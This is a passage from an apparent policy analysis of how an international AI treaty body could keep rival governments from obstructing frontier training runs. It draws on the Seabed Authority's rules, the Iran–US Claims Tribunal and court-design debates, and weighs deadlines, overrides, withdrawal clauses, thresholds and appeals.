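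A government wanting to obstruct a rival would do better to influence the Commission than the Council, because so much depends on the Commission's recommendation. The voting rules set a deadline for the Council but none for the Commission.

The Council's 60-day deadline also has a loophole, because the Council can extend it and the agreement sets no maximum. Greenpeace International (2023), which opposes seabed mining, reads the rules as letting a simple majority of the members present extend it. On that reading, 19 of the 36 members could keep postponing a plan, although rejecting it would take 24.

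### How applications have fared

The International Seabed Authority had issued 17 exploration contracts by June 2014, according to a record from its Council. By July 2026 the total had reached 31, held by 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

These figures leave out any applications that failed, so they do not give an approval rate. Some early applicants were also registered "pioneer investors", whose plans the 1994 agreement treated as approved if they came with the right documents. And members had little reason to obstruct exploration, since it does far less damage than mining and brings no minerals to market.

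The Authority has not approved any commercial mining. The 1994 agreement tried to prevent a long delay at this stage by setting a separate deadline. If a company intends to apply for approval of a mining plan, its country can ask for mining rules, and the Council must then adopt them within two years. If the Council misses that deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the plan using the Convention's general principles and any provisional rules.

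Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a mining company, used this procedure, which gave the Council until July 9, 2023 to finish the rules. Members missed the deadline and disagreed about what the agreement then required. The International Seabed Authority's *Co-Facilitators' Briefing Note* (2023), written in March by the diplomats leading the discussion, listed as an open question whether the Council could reject a plan at all. A second briefing note in July still described a need for consensus.

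Nauru (2023) argued that the Council would still have to consider and provisionally approve a plan. Japan (2023) found nothing that explicitly allowed members to put off considering an application, and pointed out that a recommended plan would be approved if the Council let the deadline pass. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), an American nonprofit, argued instead that the Council was not strictly bound to assess applications until it had adopted the rules, and that if it did assess a plan without any provisional rules, it would have to reject the plan.

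The reversed vote reassured miners, but it alarmed opponents of mining for the same reason. In a later submission, Pew warned that the rule could force the Council to approve a mining plan that the vast majority of members opposed. Some participants proposed that the Council tell the Commission to report on a plan without recommending approval or rejection. According to Greenpeace, numerous delegations supported letting the Council do this. Without a recommendation, a plan would have needed two-thirds of the votes for approval, although the 1994 agreement was designed to require two-thirds for rejection.

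If the Council can do this, a majority can disable automatic approval without amending the agreement. An AI treaty could make this harder by capping extensions and requiring the technical staff to recommend approval or rejection by a fixed date.

The Council delayed the mining rules again at its July 2026 meeting, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. This isn't good evidence that rivals are abusing the process, because more than 40 governments, including Britain, Brazil and Mexico, want a moratorium until scientists know more about the environmental risks, and most have no competing mining project to protect. But the wait is just as long for an applicant even if the objections are sincere.

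### Whether the changes eased the fear

Most industrialized countries joined after 1994. The United Nations' status record, *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, lists 151 parties. The timing suggests that the changes helped, but the voting rules were only one of them. The agreement also removed compulsory technology transfer and put mining on a commercial basis. Governments may also have joined because, once the Convention took effect, those outside it would have had no vote on the rules. The number of parties therefore doesn't show how many joined because of the chambers or the reversed vote.

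The United States signed the 1994 agreement but never ratified it. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns* argues that the changes resolved all of Reagan's objections to the mining system. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* counters that he also had other objections and would reject the treaty today.

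Reagan's July 1982 statement supports the first account, since every problem he listed concerned seabed mining. But American opponents blocked ratification of the treaty for three decades after most of those problems had been addressed, so some of them evidently object to more than the voting rules.

The United States went further in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, directing federal agencies to help companies mine the deep seabed under American law, including in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, soon announced that it would pursue commercial mining through an American subsidiary, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). Two of the company's other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, already held exploration contracts from the Authority.

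The Metals Company said in November 2026 that it expected the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to decide on its exploration license and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Another company, Deep Sea Minerals, said in June that its exploration application had cleared an early stage of the US process (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

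The faster route also has critics. Conservation groups sued NOAA in September for certifying The Metals Company's exploration application without letting the public see studies of the exploration's effects, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

The Authority's Council responded to the American plans by asking its Commission to investigate whether contractors had broken their obligations. The Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries then took the Authority to an international tribunal, in the first case of its kind. On July 18, 2026, the tribunal issued temporary orders, which the Pacific news agency PINA described as backing the companies (*ITLOS issues landmark ruling backing Nauru, Tonga Seabed Mining contractors*, 2026). The judges have not yet decided the main dispute.

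That month the Council also extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026). Under the 1994 agreement, the Authority must extend an exploration contract if the contractor has tried in good faith to do the work but events outside its control held it up, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining. The Metals Company therefore remained part of the international system through the subsidiary while it sought permission elsewhere.

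The 1994 rules protect a miner from a hostile vote on its application, but they did not make the Council finish the mining rules that companies were waiting for. Members of an AI body who lacked the votes to refuse a rival's training run could exploit the same weakness by delaying the safety standards that reviewers needed to judge it. A treaty could address this by having provisional standards ready from its first day.

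### What automatic approval could cost in safety

Automatic approval lets safe runs that rivals were holding up begin, but it also lets some dangerous ones begin. To model this trade-off, suppose a member objects to a training run and the deadline arrives with no decision. Let q be the probability that the objection is sound, H the harm from a dangerous run, and D the loss from blocking a safe one.

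The expected loss is qH if the run goes ahead and (1 − q)D if it stays blocked, so automatic approval is better only when qH < (1 − q)D.

If the chance that a run is dangerous (q) is 10 percent, automatic approval is the better rule only when the harm from a dangerous run (H) is less than nine times the loss from a safe run that doesn't go ahead (D). If losing a safe run costs $1 billion, a dangerous run would have to cost less than $9 billion. That limit rises to $99 billion if q is 1 percent and falls to $1 billion if q is 50 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured q, H or D for frontier training.

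The value of q depends on who is objecting. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposed runs are dangerous. A hostile member that objects to all of a rival's runs gives no information about which ones are dangerous, so q stays at 10 percent. An honest reviewer might object to 80 of the 100 dangerous runs and mistakenly object to 45 of the 900 safe ones. Of those 125 objections, 80 are sound, so q is 64 percent. Automatic approval would then be better only if H were less than about 0.56D.

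Letting a project proceed once the deadline passes can be sensible when a hostile member is causing the delay, but it is reckless when the member causing it is honest, and the body may not know which kind of member it is dealing with. Cases still undecided at the deadline are also likely to be riskier than average, since reviewers can settle the easy ones sooner.

The Seabed Authority's rules reduce this problem by making automatic approval depend on an expert recommendation. If the AI body's staff were as accurate as the honest reviewer, they would recommend 855 of the 900 safe runs and 20 of the 100 dangerous ones, so about 2 percent of the recommended runs would be dangerous. If a hostile member objected to every recommended run, automatic approval would be better as long as H was less than about 43D, compared with 9D without the staff's review. Real reviewers could be much less accurate,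 because they can learn little about a model before it is trained.

Requiring a recommendation also prevents runs from starting unreviewed when the staff has too many applications. Suppose the staff can review two runs a month and developers file ten applications on the same day. By a 60-day deadline, the staff would have reviewed four, and the other six runs would begin without review. If approval required a recommendation, those six would have to wait. But a government that wanted to slow everyone down could then vote to keep the staff's budget small.

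Governments also disagree about the size of H. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and would accept a halt lasting decades and the loss of some beneficial AI to avoid it. They note that nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely.

On this view, a blocked run is the safe failure. Even a selfish veto would keep a possibly dangerous model from being built, and the developer could apply again later. Automatic approval would let a run proceed whenever the process deadlocked, and a mistake might be impossible to reverse. If H includes extinction, then for any plausible D the inequality holds only if q is extremely small.

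One argument for automatic approval is that a government whose runs are repeatedly blocked may train anyway, in secret or after leaving the treaty. In the model this does not matter by itself, because such a government would go ahead with its safe runs as well as its dangerous ones, but it does matter if training without inspectors is more dangerous. If a quarter of blocked governments trained anyway and the absence of inspectors doubled the harm, then with q at 10 percent, automatic approval would be better up to an H of 13.5D, compared with 9D before. It would still be worse when the possible harm is enormous.

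A treaty could instead reserve automatic approval for runs in which the worst outcome is limited. Even the MIRI draft lets the technical staff grant a presumption of approval to medium-sized runs for purposes it treats as safe, such as medical technology, though the United States or China could veto the arrangement. Frontier runs would still need explicit approval. This division of risk seems reasonable, but it gives developers the least protection for the runs that rivals have most reason to block.

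### Overriding a refusal

A national-security override would let a government go ahead with a training run that the body had refused or failed to decide on. The government would first certify in writing that its security depended on the run. It would then notify the other members and wait a short time, perhaps two weeks, so that they could object or offer a compromise. Training could then begin, with the body's inspectors still present.

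A government that feared a hostile board would find this more reassuring than any voting rule, because it would not have to win a vote. The other members would also be better off than if that government trained in secret, because they would know about the run and could monitor it.

But the government using the override would decide for itself whether the override was justified. Almost any frontier model has some military or intelligence value, so the government could nearly always make a plausible case. If governments could use the override freely, prior approval would become little more than advance notice.

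A treaty could limit each country to one override a year. But with five to twenty frontier runs a year, as Belfield estimates, one override each for the United States and China could still exempt 10 to 40 percent of them. These would probably be the most disputed runs, including any that reviewers had refused for good reasons. The United States would also have to accept that China could use its override on a run that American inspectors considered dangerous.

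Weaker countries would gain much less from the same right. A government needs chips and data centers to use an override, and it has to withstand whatever other countries do in response. If the leading powers could cut off its supply of chips, as they could under Belfield's proposal, it might lack the chips to train a model even after winning the right to do so.

### Leaving the agreement

A government can also escape a hostile board by withdrawing from the treaty. The fullest study of how an AI agreement might end is *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Finke (2026) of ETH Zürich. It compares eight sets of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and recommends letting countries leave an AI agreement in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

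The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data center. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members need to be free of the agreement by the time the data center is finished. The notice period would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

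The MIRI draft also allows a country to withdraw only for extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests, and requires it to give twelve months' notice and surrender large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one departure could set off a race. A shorter notice period would make it easier for a country to escape a board that is abusing its power, but would give the remaining members less time to respond to a country that is leaving to build something dangerous.

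Finke rates withdrawal for extraordinary events high on preserving national sovereignty but low on accuracy, meaning how well the condition tracks whether AI has become safe. A government can have many reasons to leave that are unrelated to safety. It could even prepare a prohibited training run while still a member, give notice, and lawfully train the model four months later.

North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how hard this is to prevent. The country gave notice in 1993, reversed the decision before it took effect, and withdrew again in 2003, blaming hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. Many governments do not recognize the withdrawal. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, but they did not end its weapons program.

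The United States had used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles. President George W. Bush said the treaty kept the country from developing protection against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". Russia could not make the United States stay. North Korea faced much worse consequences for its own withdrawal. The cases differ too much to show that power alone explains the difference, but a strong country clearly has less to fear from leaving.

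The same would probably be true of AI. The United States could leave with most of the world's AI computing power and a large domestic chip industry. A country that rented its computing power from American companies might lose access to it by leaving. The other members could also enforce the MIRI draft's rule on surrendering chips far more easily against a small country than against the United States or China.

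Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Leaving out the clause would deny violators a lawful way out, but it would also trap a government whose rivals really were using the board against it. Finke warns that countries left with too little sovereignty are more likely to break an agreement.

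The agreement could also have a time limit. Finke recommends that it run for five years while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing its limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A government could then wait without accusing anyone or violating the agreement, because it would know that a hostile board could not hold it back forever. But five years is far longer than any country's current lead in AI, and companies that expected the limits to end could spend the time preparing for much larger training runs.

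Scher and colleagues mention a stronger barrier for countries worried about withdrawals. American and Chinese officials could agree to install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either side permanently shut down the other's. This would make it much harder to leave the agreement and start a race. It would also let each government disable its rival's largest AI data centers, a far more dangerous power for a hostile government to hold than the power to delay a training run.

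## Independent reviewers, fixed criteria and appeals

Deadlines and overrides limit the harm a hostile member can do once it has a say over a training run. A treaty could also give that member less say to begin with by having independent reviewers make the decision, narrowing the grounds for refusal and letting applicants appeal.

### A court shared by two enemies

Since 1981, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague has handled disputes between two hostile governments, as well as claims by citizens of either country against the other's government. Its decisions are final and binding. The tribunal came out of the 1979 hostage crisis at the US embassy in Tehran, after which the United States froze Iranian assets. Algeria acted as intermediary and recorded what each side would accept, according to the tribunal.

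Each government appoints three of the nine members, and those six choose the other three from other countries. Chambers of three, with one member from each group, can hear cases. If the six cannot agree on a third-country member, either government can ask an outside appointing authority to choose. The authority chose one of the early members this way.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Tribunal Rules of Procedure* (2018) adapt the appointment rules that a UN commission wrote for commercial arbitration. Under the commission's rules, the outside authority can also appoint a member for a side that fails to name its own. If the authority resigns, the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a separate institution in The Hague, can name a replacement. So neither government can close the tribunal by leaving seats empty, the way the United States closed the WTO's Appellate Body.

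The tribunal has resolved all of the thousands of claims by private citizens, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34*. But the two governments have kept fighting over its members. Iran asked the appointing authority to disqualify the tribunal's president, Krzysztof Skubiszewski, and two other judges, including the American Charles Brower. *Iran-US Claims Tribunal Reports*, edited by Caplan, contains the documents and the authority's decisions of September 2010. Because an outside authority decided these challenges, they did not become a vote between enemies, though even a failed challenge takes time.

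Disputes between the governments move very slowly. In 1996 Iran complained to the tribunal about sanctions and alleged American covert operations, and the tribunal still had not ruled thirty years later. It heard the largest remaining case in 2019 and was still deliberating in February 2026, according to an article republished by Mondaq. In 2020 it ordered the United States to pay about $29 million and return some Iranian property, but it is unclear how fully the United States has complied.

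Iran has nevertheless gone back to the tribunal, reportedly filing a case in 2026 over American military operations since early 2025. It may have done so more for lack of alternatives than out of confidence in the judges, since in 2018 the United States withdrew from a treaty that had let Iran sue it in another court. Still, the tribunal has survived a war between the two governments that share it, which is rare for such institutions.

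The tribunal mostly decides who owes money for past events, and a late payment is still worth something. But an AI developer that won its case after seven years would gain nothing. An AI treaty could copy how the tribunal fills its seats, but it would also need deadlines, which the tribunal lacks.

Suppose an AI body had three American, three Chinese and three third-country reviewers, and the national reviewers always voted for their own side. An American run that needed five of the nine votes would then need two of the three neutral ones. If each neutral reviewer independently approved one dangerous run in ten by mistake, the panel would approve 2.8 percent of dangerous American runs, compared with 10 percent for a panel with only one neutral reviewer.

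Requiring six votes would cut mistaken approvals to 0.1 percent. But if each neutral reviewer also mistakenly refused one safe run in ten, the share of safe runs blocked would rise from 2.8 to 27 percent, because any one of the three could now stop a run. Real reviewers might all rely on the same flawed test and make the same mistake, so a larger panel would help less than calculated here.

The neutral reviewers would come under the most pressure. The American and Chinese governments would both want to know who they were, what they owned and where they hoped to work next. Neutral experts might also be hard to find, since a specialist from a third country may have trained at an American laboratory or depend on a government that needs American chips.

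### Fixed thresholds and judgments of safety

A treaty could also leave the reviewers less to decide. Under a fixed compute threshold, they only have to compare a training run's total computation with the limit. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds it whether the developer is American or Chinese. Deciding whether the same run is "safe" requires judgment, and a hostile reviewer can present a political refusal as caution.

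But a threshold is a poor measure of danger, partly because algorithms improve. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) also warns that developers could split training among data centers that are each too small to attract an audit, and that people can transform a model's abilities by building on top of it after the main training run.

The threshold would need repeated revision, and each revision would be open to political influence. Scher and colleagues estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, if the threshold stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP for three years, developers could by the end train, without permission, a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, which is more than Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. A member whose companies benefited from the old threshold would only have to block agreement on a new one to keep it in place.

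A treaty could make the threshold fall by a factor of three each year unless the board voted to change the schedule. A member that wanted looser rules could then gain nothing by stalling. But the drafters might misjudge how fast algorithms will improve. If efficiency only doubled each year, the threshold would be 3.4 times too strict after three years. If it rose fivefold each year, the threshold would be 4.6 times too loose. The board would then have to correct the schedule, and rivals could fight over the correction.

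Governments can also favor their own companies when they set the threshold. They know roughly how large each country's projects are, so they could choose a figure that only a rival's next model would exceed. A fixed threshold is still harder to abuse than case-by-case judgment, because it will also apply to their own companies once they catch up.

A checklist would leave reviewers more discretion than a numerical threshold but less than an open question about safety. A reviewer has less room to dispute whether an accredited laboratory ran a required test than whether a model is safe. Trager and colleagues would have developers describe their training methods, data and hardware in advance, and have the firm or an outside party evaluate the risks. Firms would also have to show that they had secure systems and had obeyed earlier rules.

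Trager and colleagues mention a useful rule from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which manages testing to common standards for electrical goods. Countries may not repeat each other's tests, which keeps them from making the process more burdensome or political. For AI, this rule would stop a rival from ordering repeat tests to gain time. But if the first laboratory was careless and missed a danger, nobody else would be allowed to test for it.

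Any checklist will leave out dangers that its drafters did not foresee. Reviewers could therefore be allowed to refuse a run that met every listed requirement, but only by a large majority. If refusal required six votes on the nine-member panel, the Chinese and neutral reviewers could together refuse an American run for an unlisted danger. A seven-vote threshold would require at least one American appointee to agree. This would strongly protect against refusals made on a pretext, but if the American appointees were loyal to their government, it would also protect a dangerous run.

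### Certifying countries instead of training runs

Under the main proposal by Trager and colleagues, each country's own regulator, rather than an international body, would license large training runs, the firms that carry them out and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that had put them into law and could enforce them. It could also monitor firms directly for governments that lacked the staff and asked for help.

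Members would refuse to import products that relied on an uncertified country's AI, and could refuse to sell that country chips. A country might have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. The restrictions would then apply automatically, and it would take political effort to exempt an uncertified country.

Aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits how well each country oversees its airlines. If American officials find that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, they can bar its airlines from the United States.

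Certifying countries gives a rival fewer chances to obstruct than approving individual runs. If a country had to renew its certificate every four years, a hostile member could object only once in that period. By Belfield's estimate, a board that approved individual runs would consider 20 to 80 applications in the same four years. Under certification, developers would not have to wait for a foreign vote before starting a run, and foreign reviewers would see less of their code. Trager and colleagues consider limiting this access important because they expect some governments to use inspections to learn a rival's secrets, as many people believe happened at the IAEA.

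But a refusal would hurt a country's whole AI industry, as under Belfield's chip agreement, so the default outcome would be critical. If a certificate expired whenever members failed to renew it, a blocking minority could shut that industry out of foreign markets. If it stayed valid until a majority withdrew it, a country with a negligent regulator could keep it for years.

Certification also gives the international reviewers less direct oversight of dangerous runs. A country can have excellent laws and still let a favored company carry out a reckless run, and the reviewers might find out only at the next audit.

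Trager and colleagues admit that the powerful countries might fight over who governs the organization. The great powers share an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which makes the IAEA easier to run, but their interests in AI are more divided. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries most advanced in AI, while giving other countries, technical experts and civil society groups a voice. They also call for decision-making procedures that prevent members from using the organization for political ends outside its mandate.

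The penalties would probably be less effective against the United States or China than against a small country. Other countries could easily stop importing a small country's AI products, but would find it much harder to do without American or Chinese ones. A majority would therefore struggle to punish either of the two, whether it was acting out of hostility or had honestly found real negligence.

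### Written reasons, recusal and appeal

An applicant cannot contest a refusal without knowing the grounds for it, and a reason as vague as "the run poses unacceptable risks" gives the developer nothing to fix. If reviewers cite a listed requirement, such as protecting saved copies of the model from theft, and explain what would satisfy it, the developer can make the change and apply again. Others can also check whether the reviewers held the next applicant to the same standard. Reviewers should give reasons for approvals too, since favoritism toward an ally would otherwise leave no record.

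Recusal means that a reviewer steps aside from a case because of a personal interest in it, such as owning shares in the applicant's competitor. Whether nationality should count is harder to decide, because excluding everyone from a country with a frontier developer would remove the American and Chinese reviewers, who may know the technology best. The Claims Tribunal draws two-thirds of its members from the two sides and relies on the others for balance.

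Rivals can also abuse recusal. A government could challenge the most capable neutral reviewer a week before a decision, which would halt the case until the challenge was resolved. To limit the delay, the outside appointing authority could rule on such challenges within ten days, with a substitute ready.

The effect of an appeals process depends heavily on who can appeal. Suppose the first panel wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe runs and wrongly approves 10 percent of dangerous ones, and a separate appeal panel makes independent mistakes at the same rates. If only applicants can appeal, and every refused applicant does, the share of safe runs blocked falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. But the share of dangerous runs approved rises from 10 percent to 19 percent, because developers refused by the first panel get a second chance at a mistaken approval.

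A treaty could also let members or the technical secretariat appeal against approvals. If someone appealed every decision, both error rates would return to 10 percent, so the second panel would help only if it was more accurate or less political than the first. Rivals could also appeal against every approval to delay runs. Letting runs start during an appeal would remove that incentive, but it would also let mistakenly approved runs go ahead.

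Secrecy makes review and appeals harder because the evidence may include training code and data that a developer would never show a competitor. If the appeal panel publishes its full reasons, it may reveal how to build the model, but if it publishes only the result, outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was fair. The panel could publish a summary of its reasons and keep the technical details in a closed file, which its members would read in a secure room at the developer's site.

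Evidence that a member keeps secret is a more serious problem. A Chinese reviewer might say that Chinese intelligence had found a dangerous flaw in an American laboratory's plans but could not reveal how. If the panel accepts such claims without seeing the evidence, any government can block a run with an invented report, but if the panel ignores them, it may dismiss a true warning. A possible compromise is to let a secret report justify a short pause, perhaps two weeks, after which the member would have to show the panel its evidence or drop the objection.

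### Whether formal rules produce independence

All these safeguards depend on governments following the rules they sign. Ranjit Lall, a political scientist and one of Trager's co-authors, compared 53 international organizations in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) to test how closely their formal independence matches their independence in practice. Most of the organizations work in fields such as development, health and humanitarian aid.

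Lall measured performance with ratings from the governments of Britain, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. Most of these ratings covered whether an organization met its goals, how well it managed money and how it responded to the people it served. He scored each organization's independence from its members with six indicators. Three were whether the staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and set the agenda. The fourth was whether decisions were made by majority vote instead of unanimity. The last two measured income from sources other than governments.

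He scored every organization twice, first from its written rules and then from financial records and a survey of the organizations' heads. The two scores correlated at only 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Written rules therefore accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in practical independence.

Practical independence was associated with better performance. Lall ran six comparisons, one for each government's ratings and one for their average, and the relationship was statistically significant in five. Formal independence had no significant relationship with performance in any of the six. On the average rating, which ran from 0 to 1, each extra point of practical independence was associated with a score about 0.11 higher, compared with about 0.02 for formal independence.

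Two UN food agencies help explain these figures. Governments gave both the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme considerable independence on paper. The FAO's rules let its head propose policy and its members decide by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates make the proposals, and members almost always decide by consensus, so each has a veto. "The rules say one thing, but member states do something else," an FAO official told Lall. The World Food Programme's staff, by contrast, kept control of its plans and pushed through aid to Soviet allies, including Cuba and Vietnam, despite informal American opposition.

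This is a reason to doubt that good drafting will solve the problem, but the study has limits. Five rich donor governments supplied the performance ratings, although surveys that included developing countries broadly agreed with them. Good performance may also earn organizations more freedom, rather than result from it. Lall tested for this statistically and found the same pattern, but he advised caution about the result. The study also covered so few organizations that a weak result for formal rules does not prove that they have no effect. His indicators left out reviewers' terms, recusal and appeals, the safeguards an AI applicant would care about most.

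Lall found that organizations had more practical independence when their work was highly technical, because governments found it harder to interfere in work they did not understand. Close partnerships with outside groups also helped, since partners could lobby governments or provide money. AI review is technical, but the US and Chinese governments could ask experts at their own countries' laboratories to check the staff's work. The laboratories would also be awkward partners, because they would be applying for the organization's approval.

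In his later book, Lall argues that international institutions gain independence through alliances with nonstate actors and through discreet tasks, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Ranjit Lall's book proposes new theory why international institutions fail*. An AI body would find it hard to meet the second condition, because deciding whether an American or Chinese laboratory may train its next model would be highly conspicuous.

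### The judicial trilemma

Even if governments obeyed every rule, they could not get every quality they might want in a reviewer. The scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue that the designers of an international court can maximize at most two of independence, accountability and transparency. In their terms, a court is independent if its judges decide on the facts and the law, accountable if the judges need reappointment, and transparent if outsiders can see how each judge voted.

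A government that knows how a judge voted, and controls whether that judge keeps the job, can punish an unwelcome vote. Hiding the votes or ending reappointment removes the threat, but the first reduces transparency and the second reduces accountability.

| Court | Judges' terms | Individual positions | Value given up or at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Justice | Six years, renewable | Secret | Transparency |
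| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years, not renewable | Public | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Public | Independence |

Jennifer Hillman, who left the Appellate Body after the Obama administration declined to support her for a second term, thinks the argument is mostly right but too simple. In *Independence at the Top of the Triangle*, Hillman (2017) asks whom a judge is supposed to be accountable to. A judge who depends on many governments about equally has less reason to please any one of them. She also suggests that a court could publish dissents anonymously, which would show the disagreement without exposing anyone to punishment.

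Her own experience suggests that governments can punish judges even for opinions they didn't write. American trade officials reportedly thought she had not dissented forcefully enough in cases about import duties and similar measures. Yet she says the only case she heard that directly challenged American measures of this kind, a dispute over tires from China, ended in a ruling for the United States. She is not a neutral witness, but trade journalists reported the officials' complaints at the time.

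Keeping votes secret gives little protection when a panel is small. When the United States blocked Seung Wha Chang's second term, it cited four appeals he had decided with two other judges, and it did not need to know what he had personally written. On an AI panel with one American, one Chinese and one neutral reviewer, anyone could guess who had cast which vote in a two-to-one decision.

Hillman favors longer terms without reappointment. For AI reviewers, this would remove the most direct threat, that a government could block their reappointment, and stop governments from bargaining over each renewal. But expertise in AI becomes outdated quickly. A reviewer appointed in 2017 for nine years would have started before ChatGPT existed. Reviewers might also try to please a government or laboratory that could hire them later, so the treaty would need to restrict which jobs they could take for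 a few years after their terms end.

A protected reviewer could still be reckless. If one approved almost everything, members worried about safety could not block that reviewer's reappointment, because reviewers would serve only one term. Hillman would hold judges to their mandate by letting governments issue binding interpretations of the rules. Members of an AI body could similarly tighten the criteria for future runs by a broad majority, but they could not dismiss a reviewer or reopen a decision. The outside appointing authority could remove a reviewer for proven misconduct, such as taking a bribe, but not for an unpopular vote.

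### Making abuse visible and costly

Defenders of formal rules can accept most of this and still think the rules are worth having, because safeguards can reduce abuse without preventing all of it. Others can see when a government ignores a published criterion or a ruling on appeal. Lall himself writes that breaking formal rules can seriously damage a government's reputation, including in other areas of policy, and that the damage grows with the gap between rules and practice.

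Reviewers' voting records could expose bias that no single vote would reveal. Suppose honest reviewers object to about two in ten American runs, and one reviewer objects to nine out of ten. If each objection were independent, an honest reviewer would have about a four in a million chance of doing this. But after only three runs, an honest reviewer would have about a 10 percent chance of objecting to at least two. Because there are so few frontier runs each year, a hostile reviewer could do a good deal of damage before the evidence became convincing.

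Keeping these records also conflicts with hiding votes to protect reviewers. The appointing authority could keep individual votes confidential and publish only a warning when a reviewer's voting pattern was extreme. But outsiders would then have to trust the authority's analysis, and an honest reviewer who had found a real problem in one country's methods might look biased.

Exposure will not always stop a powerful government. Hillman describes how other countries publicly condemned the veto of Chang, but the United States went on to block every appointment. A smaller country that depends on others for chips or trade would have found that criticism harder to ignore.
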